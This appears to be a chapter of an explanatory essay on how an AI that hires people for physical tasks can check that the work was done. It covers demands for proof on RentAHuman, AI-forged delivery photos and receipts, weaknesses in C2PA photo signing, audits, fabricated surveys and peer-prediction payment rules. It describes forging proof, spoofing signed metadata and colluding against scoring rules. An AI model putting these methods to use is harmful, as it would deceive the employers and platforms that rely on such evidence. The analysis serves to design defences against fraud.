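Staff can't make up for an instruction the AI never gave. Two psychiatry researchers visited Andon Market in June to buy mugs and found Luna offline. The employee on duty couldn't sell them any because nobody had authorised him to accept any form of payment. The Next Web reports that the purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and that the mugs arrived broken.

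The baristas also had reasons to speak up that a hired stranger lacks. They had to work with whatever Mona ordered, and correcting her didn't put their wages at risk. If someone hired to visit a well notices that the form omits the well's depth, he can fill in the form as it is and collect his $20 without writing to the AI and waiting for an answer.

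## Can the AI demand proof that a job was done?

An AI principal can refuse to pay until a worker proves that they did the job. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, the site RentAHuman promises that workers are paid only once the AI agent is fully satisfied, and workers have to send suitable evidence, such as photographs. The easier this evidence is to forge, the less the requirement deters cheating.

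### What employers ask for

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare collected listings on 31 May 2026, nearly all from RentAHuman. Two coders independently recorded which kinds of evidence each listing demanded, and a third settled their disagreements. The most common demand was written confirmation, which is often only the worker's word that the job was done. It appeared in 57.8 per cent of the 779 listings that advertised a task. Smaller shares asked for a photograph (37.1 per cent), proof of identity (30.9 per cent), a video (26.6 per cent) and proof of location (10.7 per cent).

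Almost half of the listings involved doing something in the physical world. At least three-quarters of those did not require proof of the worker's location, though a photograph may sometimes have provided it.

Of the 72 listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 56.9 per cent included a request for photographs, compared with 35.1 per cent of the 676 labelled human. Only two of the 72 included a request for proof of location. YeckehZaare also found that 75.0 per cent of the agent-labelled listings and 55.3 per cent of the human-labelled ones involved at least one of physical action, proof of location, or repeated checks.

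YeckehZaare rightly calls that difference a hypothesis. The comparison was chosen after the data had been examined, nobody verified the labels, and the 72 listings appeared under only 20 names. Thirty of the listings were for research fieldwork, a category that made up less than 8 per cent of the human-labelled listings. Without fieldwork, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

All these figures describe demands in advertisements. More than half of the listings had already been cancelled, and YeckehZaare did not see what workers sent in or whether anyone paid them. A listing's status is also weak evidence that the job was done. In their earlier sample from the same site, Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 listings marked as completed, but 35 of them showed no workers.

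Demands for proof also burden honest workers, who may have to spend time filming themselves. More demanding listings had slightly fewer applicants per place, but YeckehZaare found no difference after accounting for how long each listing had been up.

Seven of the listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's February sample came from an automated system called GroundAssist. They offered to pay people to phone a public library and send the answers, in a fixed format, to a web address where software could collect them. Some of the addresses began with 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so they made sense for a program running on the same machine but not for a person waiting for replies. Mehta and Deshkumar concluded that no human reviewed the answers. Whether anyone made the calls is unclear, because listings posted through that channel had filled only 0.4 per cent of their places. But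 the system had chosen a task that a second caller could check in a few minutes by asking the library the same question.

### Photographs

A genuine photograph of a wet tape beside a well shows that somebody lowered a tape into some well, but not which well or when. An image generator can make a similar picture in seconds at almost no cost. The AI principal could ask the visitor to include a card with a code it sent that morning, which would rule out old photographs, but a generator can add the card too.

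*A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026) describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered, and sent an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's front door as proof. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the picture beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like it. DoorDash banned the driver and refunded the order. SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries* reports that replies to Hobart's post suggested the driver had done this repeatedly.

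The forgery may have been harder than it looks. The Takeout's *DoorDash AI Delivery Scam Gets One Driver Banned In Texas* explains that drivers normally have to take the photograph inside DoorDash's app and can't upload one from their gallery. Hobart guessed that the driver had used a modified phone and somebody else's account. An employer that controls the app can therefore make forgery harder, but an AI that receives pictures through a marketplace's messages lacks that control.

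The AI also has nobody like Hobart, who wanted his food and could recognize his own door. A farmer who isn't expecting a visitor won't complain when none comes. In a Georgia case, store managers were the ones who noticed something was wrong. Police there allege that a man used AI to help create fake accounts and pose as a delivery driver, according to WSB-TV's *Man uses AI- created accounts to pose as delivery driver, police say* (2026).

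Forgers can also alter a real photograph. Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* describes an Indian customer who received a tray of eggs with one cracked and used an AI tool to make the whole tray look broken. A visitor could alter the number on a tape in the same way. This would save him little work if he had already made the trip, but he might do it because he had measured carelessly or dropped the tape down the well.

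The food delivery company Zomato grew suspicious of its customers because complaints about smashed cakes suddenly rose. An AI principal can look for such patterns across all the reports it receives, even when each photograph is convincing. But 20 forged photographs from 20 different people may have nothing unusual in common.

### Photographs signed by the camera

Some cameras and phones can cryptographically sign a picture as they take it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A device or program that follows it attaches a signed record of where the file came from and how it has been edited, and the signature should reveal later tampering. The first consumer camera with this feature, a Leica, appeared in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment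 Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed the coalition's tests by May 2026.

Many honest visitors will not own a product that signs photographs. Those who do may still send an unsigned picture, because screenshots and most upload methods remove the signature record. An AI principal that rejected every unsigned photograph would mostly punish honest people.

A valid signature is better evidence, but it has failed in tests. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that they could replace a picture's timestamp without detection. They also put a false location into a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed it without a warning. The phone had stored the location outside the signature, which the standard allows for some data so that people can remove it for privacy. The Pixel 10 was the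 first device to reach the coalition's highest security level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The phone and a later version of the standard include some of the changes the researchers suggested, but the current version, 2.4, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

A photographer named Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. Nikon later revoked the camera's certificate. Months after that, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one checking tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid, and neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

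PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that Horshack's method required two camera bodies and a good knowledge of Nikon's file format. Few people would go to this trouble to avoid a $15 drive. In an earlier, simpler experiment, he used a photograph of a screenshot. A visitor with a signing camera could likewise generate a picture of a well, display it on a good screen and photograph it. The signature would be genuine because the camera did take the photograph.

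*Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that when a phone signs pictures in software, the program can certify that it received certain pixels but can't verify that they came from the camera's sensor. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence results and that trustworthy capture needs secure hardware inside the device. The study comes from Microsoft, which helped found the coalition and so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

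### Location, video and live calls

An unaltered location record shows where a phone was, but not who was carrying it or whether that person did the job. One of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar found, posted through a channel for AI agents under the name "Claude", offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with their GPS data intact. But Young and colleagues note that anyone can easily edit ordinary photo data, so faking a location takes only a few minutes. A continuous record of the journey would be harder to fake than a single point, although software could produce one too.

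An unbroken video from the farm gate to the well and then to the tape can link the place to the measurement, and a forger has to keep many more details consistent than in a photograph. The AI can also compare the yard in the video with satellite pictures. This protection will weaken as video generators improve, and *Signing Right Away* describes how an attacker can feed a false video stream into a device.

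A live video call makes it harder to prepare a fake in advance. The AI can ask the visitor to turn towards the road, lower the tape a second time, or hand the phone to the farmer, and it can hold a hundred such calls at little cost. To cheat, the visitor would have to alter live video as the requests came in, or find another well and a friend willing to play the farmer. Either would probably cost him more than the $15 trip. But a remote farm may have no phone signal, and an AI that insisted on a call would reject honest reports from farms whose wells it may most need to know about.

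### Receipts and other people's records

The AI might ask for a receipt for petrol bought near the farm. Receipts were once tedious to forge, but AI can now generate them. AppZen, a software company that checks expense claims, found that AI-generated images made up none of the fraudulent documents it flagged in March 2025, about 14 per cent in September (ICAEW, 2025) and 70.8 per cent by mid-May 2026. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that the May figure covers 1,471 receipts from 745 employees, claiming $148,143 in all.

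These are shares of the fakes that AppZen caught, and the company sells software to detect them. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that AppZen's co-founder also said fakes remain an extremely small share of all receipts. The figures therefore show that forgers have changed tools, but they don't measure how many employees cheat.

The average AI-generated receipt was for about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates. PYMNTS suggests that people choose small amounts to stay below the limit at which a company examines a claim. An AI principal could examine every receipt, but a well-made fake may contain no sign of forgery. To catch such fakes, PYMNTS describes comparing the receipt with the card company's record of the purchase.

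If the AI gives the visitor a virtual payment card for petrol, the record comes from a payment company rather than from him, and the company has no stake in whether he earns his $20. The record still shows only that somebody used the card at a petrol station. Large frauds can also get past a company's own records. In 2025, a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal more than $2.5 million from DoorDash for deliveries that never occurred, according to Fortune's *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025).

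### Paying for a second look

The AI can also audit a sample of reports by sending an independent second visitor to check the well. Suppose this visitor charges $25, because he has to go at short notice, and always exposes a fake. The earlier condition for honest work then gives the share of reports the AI has to audit when faking is free.

| Future gains the visitor would lose if caught | Audit rate needed | Cost per report | Cost for 100 reports |
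|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 15% | $3.75 | $375 |
| None | 75% | $18.75 | $1,875 |

Checking nearly doubles the price of a one-off survey of strangers. An AI that can credibly offer repeat work saves $1,500 on the same 100 farms. The visitors should not know in advance which farms the AI will choose.

Alternatively, the AI could use gold questions, like the trial well for applicants, by mixing a few wells of known depth into the survey, perhaps ones where it has a sensor. Online, an employer can put the same gold question to thousands of workers for almost nothing. In the well survey, each one costs as much as a full visit and gives the AI no new information about the district. If one well in every five is gold, the AI pays $100 for four useful reports, which adds $5 to the price of each. Auditing one report in five costs the same.

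The AI already knows the depth of the gold well, so it can check a report as soon as it arrives, without having to trust a second person. But this works only while the depth is secret. A faker can look it up if it comes from a public monitoring network, and visitors who know each other can share it.

A third method is to send two ordinary visitors to the same farm without telling either about the other. Suppose a fifth of visitors fake their reports, independently. Out of 100 farms, 64 will have two honest reports, 32 will have one fake and 4 will have two. The AI needs a third visit wherever the figures disagree, because it can't tell who is lying. If the figures disagree at all 36 farms with a fake report, the extra visits cost $2,720 in total, more than auditing at 75 per cent. Using this method at only 15 randomly chosen farms would cost about $400.

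Assigning the same job twice doesn't expose faking if the made-up answers agree. Two people who both write down the district's typical depth will seem to confirm each other, and so will two accounts that belong to the same person. The AI could allow for this by paying less for answers that are easy to guess, which is one of the ideas behind schemes that score reports against one another.

### Who checks the second visitor?

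The table assumes the auditor makes the trip, but he has the same temptation as the first visitor, since he can save $15 by staying home.

An auditor who knows what the first visitor reported can confirm it without going to check. If a fifth of auditors do this, auditing 15 per cent of reports catches only 12 per cent of fakes. If the AI hides the first figure, an auditor who stays at home has to invent a depth, which will usually disagree with the first report, honest or not. The AI then catches 15 per cent of fakes but also wrongly rejects 3 per cent of honest reports. The first visitor's incentive to do the job depends on the gap between these two rates, which is 12 percentage points in both cases. To raise it to 15, the AI has to audit 18.75 per cent of reports, which costs $4.69 per report.

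Hiding the figure is still the better design, because the AI can't distinguish a false confirmation from a true one. If the two depths disagree, something is wrong, and the AI can pay for a third visit.

The AI could also audit the auditors, then audit those who audited them, and so on. If each layer checks 15 per cent of the visits made by the layer below, at $25 a check, even an endless series adds only $4.41 to the cost of each report. But any real series has a last layer, which nobody checks. If everyone involved cares only about money, the people in that layer will skip their visits. The people below them then won't be caught if they skip theirs, so they will do the same, and so on down to the first visitor.

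A chain of audits works if somebody at the top has a reason to be honest other than the risk of being audited. A licensed surveyor, for example, could lose his licence for inventing results. The AI needs very few such people, because each layer is much smaller than the one below. A hundred reports require 15 audits, and those require two or three checks of their own. Even if the AI pays a surveyor $200 for each of these final checks, they add only about $4.50 to the cost of a report.

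Sensors in a few wells could do the same job more cheaply over several seasons. However, an AI that hires a stranger to install one must first check that he actually put it in the well. Records that other people keep for their own purposes avoid some of this difficulty. An electricity company's meter readings, for example, might show that a farm's pump has been running longer each week to raise the same amount of water. The company has no stake in the survey, but it may have no reason to share the data.

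### What survey organisations know about invented interviews

Survey organisations have sent interviewers door to door for decades, and some of them invent the answers. Americans call this "curbstoning", after the interviewer who sits on the kerb and fills in the forms himself.

Finn and Ranchhod (2017), in *Genuine Fakes*, describe a large South African household survey in which fabrication affected about 7 per cent of the sample. The organisers discovered it while interviewers were still in the field and had the households interviewed again, which let Finn and Ranchhod compare the invented answers with real ones. The invented answers would hardly have affected the survey's averages, but they would have substantially altered conclusions about how households changed over time. Finn and Ranchhod estimated that the investigation was worth at least 24 times its cost.

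The seven per cent figure comes from one survey, so it is not a general rate. Like any such figure, it counts only the fakes that somebody found. These interviewers also worked for an organisation with supervisors, whereas an AI hiring strangers would have none.

The usual defence is a back-check, in which a supervisor phones or revisits some of the households, asks whether the interviewer came, and repeats a few questions whose answers shouldn't have changed. An AI principal could phone every farmer for much less than the price of a second visit. It should find the phone numbers itself, because a dishonest interviewer can supply a friend's. Some organisations also record parts of interviews. An AI can listen to every recording, but an interviewer could fake one by acting out the conversation with a friend or generating the voices.

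Statistical checks need no further contact with the household, but their results can be hard to interpret. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2016) looked for interviewers who copy a completed questionnaire and change a few answers. They treated two questionnaires as suspicious if more than 85 per cent of their answers matched. After examining about a thousand international surveys, they concluded that roughly one in five probably contained substantial duplicated data.

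The Pew Research Center, whose surveys were among those examined, replied that honest people can also give nearly identical answers. How often they do depends on the number of questions, the number of possible answers, the sample size and how similar people in the population are.

A small calculation supports Pew's objection. Suppose 100 farmers in each of two districts answer 20 yes-or-no questions honestly and independently. In a district where opinion is evenly divided on every question, only about 2 per cent of farmers will match another farmer on more than 85 per cent of their answers. In a district where nine farmers in ten give the same answer to each question, about 93 per cent will. One fixed threshold therefore can't suit both districts.

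Some of the surveys that Kuriakose and Robbins flagged may still contain real fraud, so a near-duplicate is a reason to look further. An AI principal could check whether the matches cluster around one visitor. Similar answers from farmers would not explain such a cluster unless he had visited an unusually uniform area, so the AI could then send its auditors to the farms he visited.

### A real visit can bring back a false answer

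A signed record can show that nobody has changed a picture since the camera signed it, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that it cannot establish that the scene itself is true. Every proof that someone visited a place has the same limit. A visitor may film the whole trip to the right farm and still measure the well wrongly, and an auditor who makes the same mistake will confirm the wrong figure.

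The interview is even harder to verify. A recording can prove that the farmer said his eastern well would fail first, but not why he said it. He may believe it, he may be hoping for a grant, or he may have guessed because the visitor seemed to want an answer. If a second visitor hears the same answer the next day, the AI learns only that the farmer is consistent.

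## Can a payment rule draw out the truth when nothing can be checked?

When an AI principal has no correct answer to check a report against, it may still have other people's reports on the same question. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that score each report against those other reports. The rules rely on the fact that two people who have looked at the same well share some information about it, while people who invent their answers at home usually don't.

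The simplest rule pays people whenever their answers match. In a computer game that Von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004, two players saw the same picture and scored by typing the same label. Paying for matches discourages expertise, as Lehmann (2024) explains in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of matching with "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. In the well survey, if nine wells in ten survive the summer, a visitor who sees signs of trouble would still have a better chance of matching by reporting that the well is fine, because the next visitor will probably say so.

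### Paying for a prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed paying people for how well their reports predict someone else's report. In its example, half of all products are good. Buyers of a good product are satisfied 85 per cent of the time, and buyers of a bad one 45 per cent of the time. A dissatisfied buyer still sees a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, so if she were paid for matching the next buyer's report, she would hide her complaint.

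Under their rule, she only reports her experience, and the system turns her report into a forecast. A complaint becomes a 54 per cent chance that the next buyer will be satisfied, and praise becomes a 71 per cent chance. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that her forecast assigned to what the next buyer actually says. If she is dissatisfied, her expected score is −0.69 for complaining and −0.75 for pretending to be satisfied. Adding a constant makes the payments positive without changing which answer is better.

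Miller and colleagues proved that honesty is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning each person loses by lying if everyone else is honest. They also showed that scaling up the payments enough can make it worthwhile to find out the answer. But the proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how common good products are, and that the system knows these beliefs and how often good and bad products satisfy their buyers. An AI that has just started asking about a farming district would not know the equivalent facts about wells.

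The proof also doesn't cover cases where other people lie. If every buyer claims to be satisfied, each scores −0.34, higher than the honest buyers' average of −0.63, and nobody gains by being the only one to complain. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium, because the reports no longer depend on what anyone saw. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names such equilibria and the need to know people's starting beliefs as the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice.

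Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoided the need to know those beliefs in advance by asking people for them. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers score well if they are more common than people collectively predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

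Suppose the AI asks several hundred well owners whether their wells ran dry last year and what share of owners they think will say yes. If 30 per cent say yes and the average prediction was 20 per cent, each "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. An owner whose well ran dry will tend to think dry wells are more common than his neighbours suppose, so he should expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. Prelec showed that truthful answers maximise the expected score even for people who believe they are in a minority.

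This result also depends on people sharing the same starting beliefs and on the others answering truthfully. The original rule needs many respondents because it compares predictions with the actual shares. Lehmann describes later versions that need only two or three people, but cites findings that Prelec's rule has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

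Another approach is to give each worker several questions of the same kind. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) describes a rule that rewards two workers for agreeing on the same question, then subtracts the agreement expected if they had ignored the question.

Suppose two workers visit the same wells, talk to different neighbours, and say whether each well will fail early in the summer. Half of the wells will fail early. Each worker is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The AI adds a point if their answers about the same well match, and subtracts one if their answers about two different wells match.

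Honest workers agree about a well when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their answers about different wells match half the time, so their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If both always say "early", their answers always match, whether the wells are the same or different, so they score 0. If both guess at random, their answers match half the time in either case, which also gives 0.

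Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anybody more. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions. It assumes that workers who try are right at least half the time and that those who don't try do no better than a coin toss.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) extended the rule to questions with more than two answers. Their rule, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as agreeing if they occur together more often than by chance, so "fails in June" and "fails in July" might count as agreement. They proved that no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and that honesty pays strictly more than answering without looking. As *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) explains, the AI must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. Shnayder and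 colleagues also give a version that estimates this from reports on many tasks.

These scores are noisy. In a single comparison, an honest worker gains a point 34 per cent of the time, loses one 16 per cent of the time, and otherwise scores zero. Since honest work earns only 0.18 points on average, each point must be worth about $83 to cover a $15 trip. An honest worker who lost a point would then owe the AI $83, which the AI could not collect from a stranger. The AI could avoid this by adding $83 to every payment, but the average visit would then cost about $98 instead of $20.

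Averaging over many wells makes the score more reliable. An honest worker outscores a random guesser about 70 per cent of the time after ten independent comparisons, and about 97 per cent of the time after a hundred. The rule therefore works better with a few local people who already know many of the wells than with strangers who each visit one farm. It also requires at least two people to judge every well.

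### When both workers ask the same chatbot

Suppose both workers stay at home and copy the answers of the same language model, which outputs "early" for half of the wells. They agree about every well, but their answers about different wells match only half the time. Their score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, nearly three times what honest workers get.

The rule fails even if only one worker copies the model's answers. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers', a copyist agrees with an honest partner on about 62 per cent of wells. He scores 0.12, only 0.06 less than if he did the work. At $83 a point, that difference is worth $5, but copying saves him a $15 trip. The AI would have to pay $250 a point to make the trip worthwhile. If more than about 14 per cent of the other workers copy, copying scores higher than honest work, so paying more per point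 no longer helps.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a fix that suits an AI principal. The AI asks its own copy of the model about every well and sorts the wells into two groups by answer. It then scores the workers as before, but takes both wells in each comparison from the same group. Workers who copy the model give the same answer for every well in a group, so they agree about different wells as often as about the same one.

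Of the wells that the model expects to fail early, 70 per cent will, so an honest worker says "early" for 62 per cent of them (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Two honest answers about different wells in the group match with probability 0.62² + 0.38², or about 0.53. Subtracting this from 0.68 leaves honest workers with 0.15.

| Two workers judging the same wells | Original score | Score within groups |
|---|---|---|
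| Both are honest | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Both guess, or both always say "early" | 0 | 0 |
| One is honest and one copies the model (copyist's score) | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |

If the partner is honest, the AI now has to pay about $99 a point to cover the cost of the trip, down from $250. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time, the honest score would fall to 0.03, but the AI would then have little reason to hire anyone.

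The zeros in the table assume that the model always gives the same answer about a given well, but models often vary from one run to the next. If each run produces the model's usual answer 90 per cent of the time, two copyists score about 0.12 within the groups, because they still tend to agree on wells where the AI's own run produced the unusual answer. The AI can bring their score back to zero by running the model many times and grouping the wells by its most common answer, provided the departures from that answer are independent.

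Zhang and colleagues found this leftover correlation in data from four labelling tasks, in which people had judged whether online comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, or had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Even when the copied answers and the principal's sample came from the same model, grouping reduced the correlation without removing it. But people's answers correlated more strongly with each other than with the model's. When the two samples came from different models, the leftover correlation was often much larger. If the principal doesn't know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

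They then replaced some of the original workers with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the workforce copied GPT-4, while others guessed at random or mostly gave the most common answer. On the chatbot comparisons, a randomly chosen original worker outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85 per cent of the time with the groups, compared with 70 per cent under Correlated Agreement without them. In the worst tenth of trials, the figure without the groups was 43 per cent or lower, which is worse than chance. On the other three tasks, the groups raised the average by only one or two percentage points.

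The test has some weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues treated all the original workers as honest, though some may have been cheating already. The five models they tested are now old, and the cheats followed simple strategies. Their proof also doesn't rule out that someone who does the work and then blends his answer with a model's could earn more than an honest worker. Because he has at least done the work, he should worry an AI principal less than someone who only copies a model's answer.

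### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Workers can match their answers without visiting the wells, even if they don't use a language model. If the wells are numbered, two workers can agree to say "early" for every even number and "late" for every odd one. They score 0.50 this way, and grouping the wells by the model's answers doesn't stop them, because those answers are unrelated to the wells' numbers.

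Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, based a general critique of peer prediction on signals like this, which take little effort to observe. Their main example is students who grade each other's essays. Two students can agree by looking at an essay's length or grammatical mistakes without following its argument. Gao and colleagues proved that for any rule that works for three or more people without advance knowledge of how their information is distributed, there are situations where everyone would be better off reporting a low-effort signal than doing the work. Such a rule depends only on the pattern of the reports, which doesn't show which signal the principal wanted.

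Strangers still have to settle on the same signal. Two visitors who have never spoken are unlikely to both choose even numbers, and the AI could prevent this by numbering the wells differently for each visitor. It can't hide everything they might use, such as whether a well is on high ground. A chatbot is the more serious threat, because two visitors can each consult it privately and give matching answers without intending to collude.

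Dasgupta and Ghosh found that, in their model, if there is any chance that a worker's partner reliably tells the truth, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even if the AI doesn't know who the trustworthy people are. But the model assumes that lazy workers guess independently. If they use the well numbers instead, a worker scores more by being honest only when he expects at least 74 per cent of his partners to be honest too.

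Gao and colleagues argued that a principal with access to some trusted reports should drop peer prediction. The principal can instead compare a few randomly chosen reports with trusted ones and pay a flat fee for the rest. Adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined to these spot checks never reduced the number of checks needed to make honesty the best outcome for everyone. With spot checks, the principal only has to persuade one person at a time, rather than move a whole group away from a comfortable agreement as peer prediction requires.

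The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, because honesty has to be better for everyone than any form of coordination, including forms that strangers might never discover. It also counts the checks but not the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable when the rewards are grades or points on a website. An AI principal pays in dollars, so the result doesn't show which method is cheaper for it.

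The AI needs the well survey's forecasts in May, but it can also hold back part of the fee until October, when it can find out which wells ran dry. Lehmann recommends comparing answers with the truth whenever possible, and notes that the incentive remains even if the principal has only a chance of learning the truth. But workers would have to trust an unknown employer for five months, and somebody would have to go back to the wells. Peer prediction is more useful when workers won't wait or nobody will ever learn the answer.

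### Do people respond to the rules?

Lehmann concluded that the evidence for these rules is too limited and weak to recommend using them yet. One reason is that most of the rules are hard to explain, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

A 2014 experiment, also led by Gao, shows what can happen when people do understand the payment rule. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds, and the researchers showed them what each outcome would pay. The players quickly learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that paid more. A control group paid a flat fee was more truthful. But telling the truth in this game took no effort, so the flat fee didn't have to motivate anyone to do unpleasant work.

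Results for Prelec's rule look better at first. Weaver and Prelec asked people how much of their earnings they would donate to charity. On average, they offered 77 per cent when the question was hypothetical and 44 per cent when the donation was real. A third group answered the hypothetical question under Prelec's rule and offered 47 per cent, close to the figure for real donations.

However, the researchers had told this group only that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the rule. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and points out that it would work just as well with no rule behind it. The assurance is also true only if other people are honest, which an AI principal can't promise. Regular workers may learn to ignore it. In an experiment by Barrage and Lee, the assurance made only women and inexperienced participants more honest.

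Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments comes closer to testing the rule itself. Participants marked the names they recognised on a list that included invented ones. Nobody told them that honest answers would score best, but they saw their scores after each answer, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on.

The experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee is the most relevant to the well survey because it measured effort. Participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles the experimenters had chosen. Before guessing, they could do an extra unpaid task to see a marble from the chosen box, much as a visitor has to drive to a farm to learn about its well. One group's pay depended on how their guesses compared with other people's, and the researchers explained the payments in full. This group did more of the extra tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer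 than people paid according to whether they guessed correctly. Lehmann also reports that a very similar rule made no difference to honesty in a separate study.

An AI principal would also have to design its payment rule correctly. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using language models for research in economic theory, describes an AI-assisted attempt to obtain honest grades through peer prediction. The system's own reviewing stage rejected the attempt. The paper adds that if a worker's score doesn't depend on what he has observed, always giving the same answer pays at least as well as answering honestly.

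### When nobody else knows

Peer prediction can catch some of the invented interviews that measuring a well would miss. If the AI sends two visitors to the same farmers and asks them to report which well each farmer expects to fail first, honest visitors' reports will match much more often for the same farmer than for different farmers. But this only tests whether the visitors passed on what they heard, not whether the farmers told them the truth.

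Paying the farmers under such a rule might not help. Lehmann notes that the rules assume people don't care what the principal does with their answers. A farmer who hopes the survey will lead to a grant for a new well does care, and a few dollars for agreeing with his neighbours won't outweigh that hope.

The farmer's explanation of how he can tell is harder to score than a choice between wells, but a language model can help. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a language model to estimate how much reading one answer raises the probability of another. If several farmers independently mention the same change in the water, each account makes the others easier to predict and earns a higher score. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses a related score that works with any commercial language model, and studies what happens when those being evaluated try to game the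 score. Both papers evaluate AI systems rather than hired people. In the survey, two accounts written by the same chatbot would also predict each other well, so the AI would have to compare the submitted accounts with ones its own model produces.

If only one farmer notices that the water "tastes tired", he would earn little under any of these rules for reporting it, since nobody else's account makes his more likely. Like the player who recognises the Iberian lynx, he would earn the most by saying whatever the other farmers will say. The AI hires people largely for the local knowledge that Hayek described, which often only one person has. It has to question that person directly to find out whether he has it.

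## Can an interview tell someone who knows from someone who bluffs?

Suppose one farmer tells the AI principal that he can identify failing wells by the taste of their water. Nobody else in the district claims this, so the AI has no second report to compare with his. He may be bluffing, he may know but exaggerate because he hopes for a grant, or he may know but be unable to explain how. These problems need different tests, since a bluffer can tell a fluent story and a real expert can have a reason to lie.

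### Questions with known answers

The AI can start by asking the farmer about wells whose history it already knows. Roger Cooke's classical model, a standard method for combining experts' estimates, scores each expert's answers to such questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) explains that whoever runs the survey knows the answers to these "seed questions" and the experts don't.

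For each question, the expert usually gives three figures. He thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below the low figure, a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the high one, and an even chance of falling on either side of the middle one. If he judges his own uncertainty well, then over many questions 5 per cent of the true values will lie below his low figures, 45 per cent between low and middle, 45 per cent between middle and high, and 5 per cent above. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that an expert who is perfectly calibrated would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. To find it, one calculates

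2q × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and looks the result up in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Here q is the number of questions, the sᵢ are the shares of true values that fell in each of the four bands, and the pᵢ are the expected shares.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. The product is the expert's weight. The table shows three people who each answer ten questions about wells, with made-up information scores.

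| | True values in each band, from lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driller who knows the district | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Cautious newcomer | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 14% |
| Confident bluffer | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | Under 1% |

The bluffer gives the narrowest ranges, but six of his ten don't contain the true value. When the AI can question only one farmer, it has no other answers to weigh against his, so the calibration score helps it decide whether to use his answers at all.

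*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) shows the method in use. Its researchers asked experts about past changes in food prices, then gave those who did best the most weight in a forecast of future changes.

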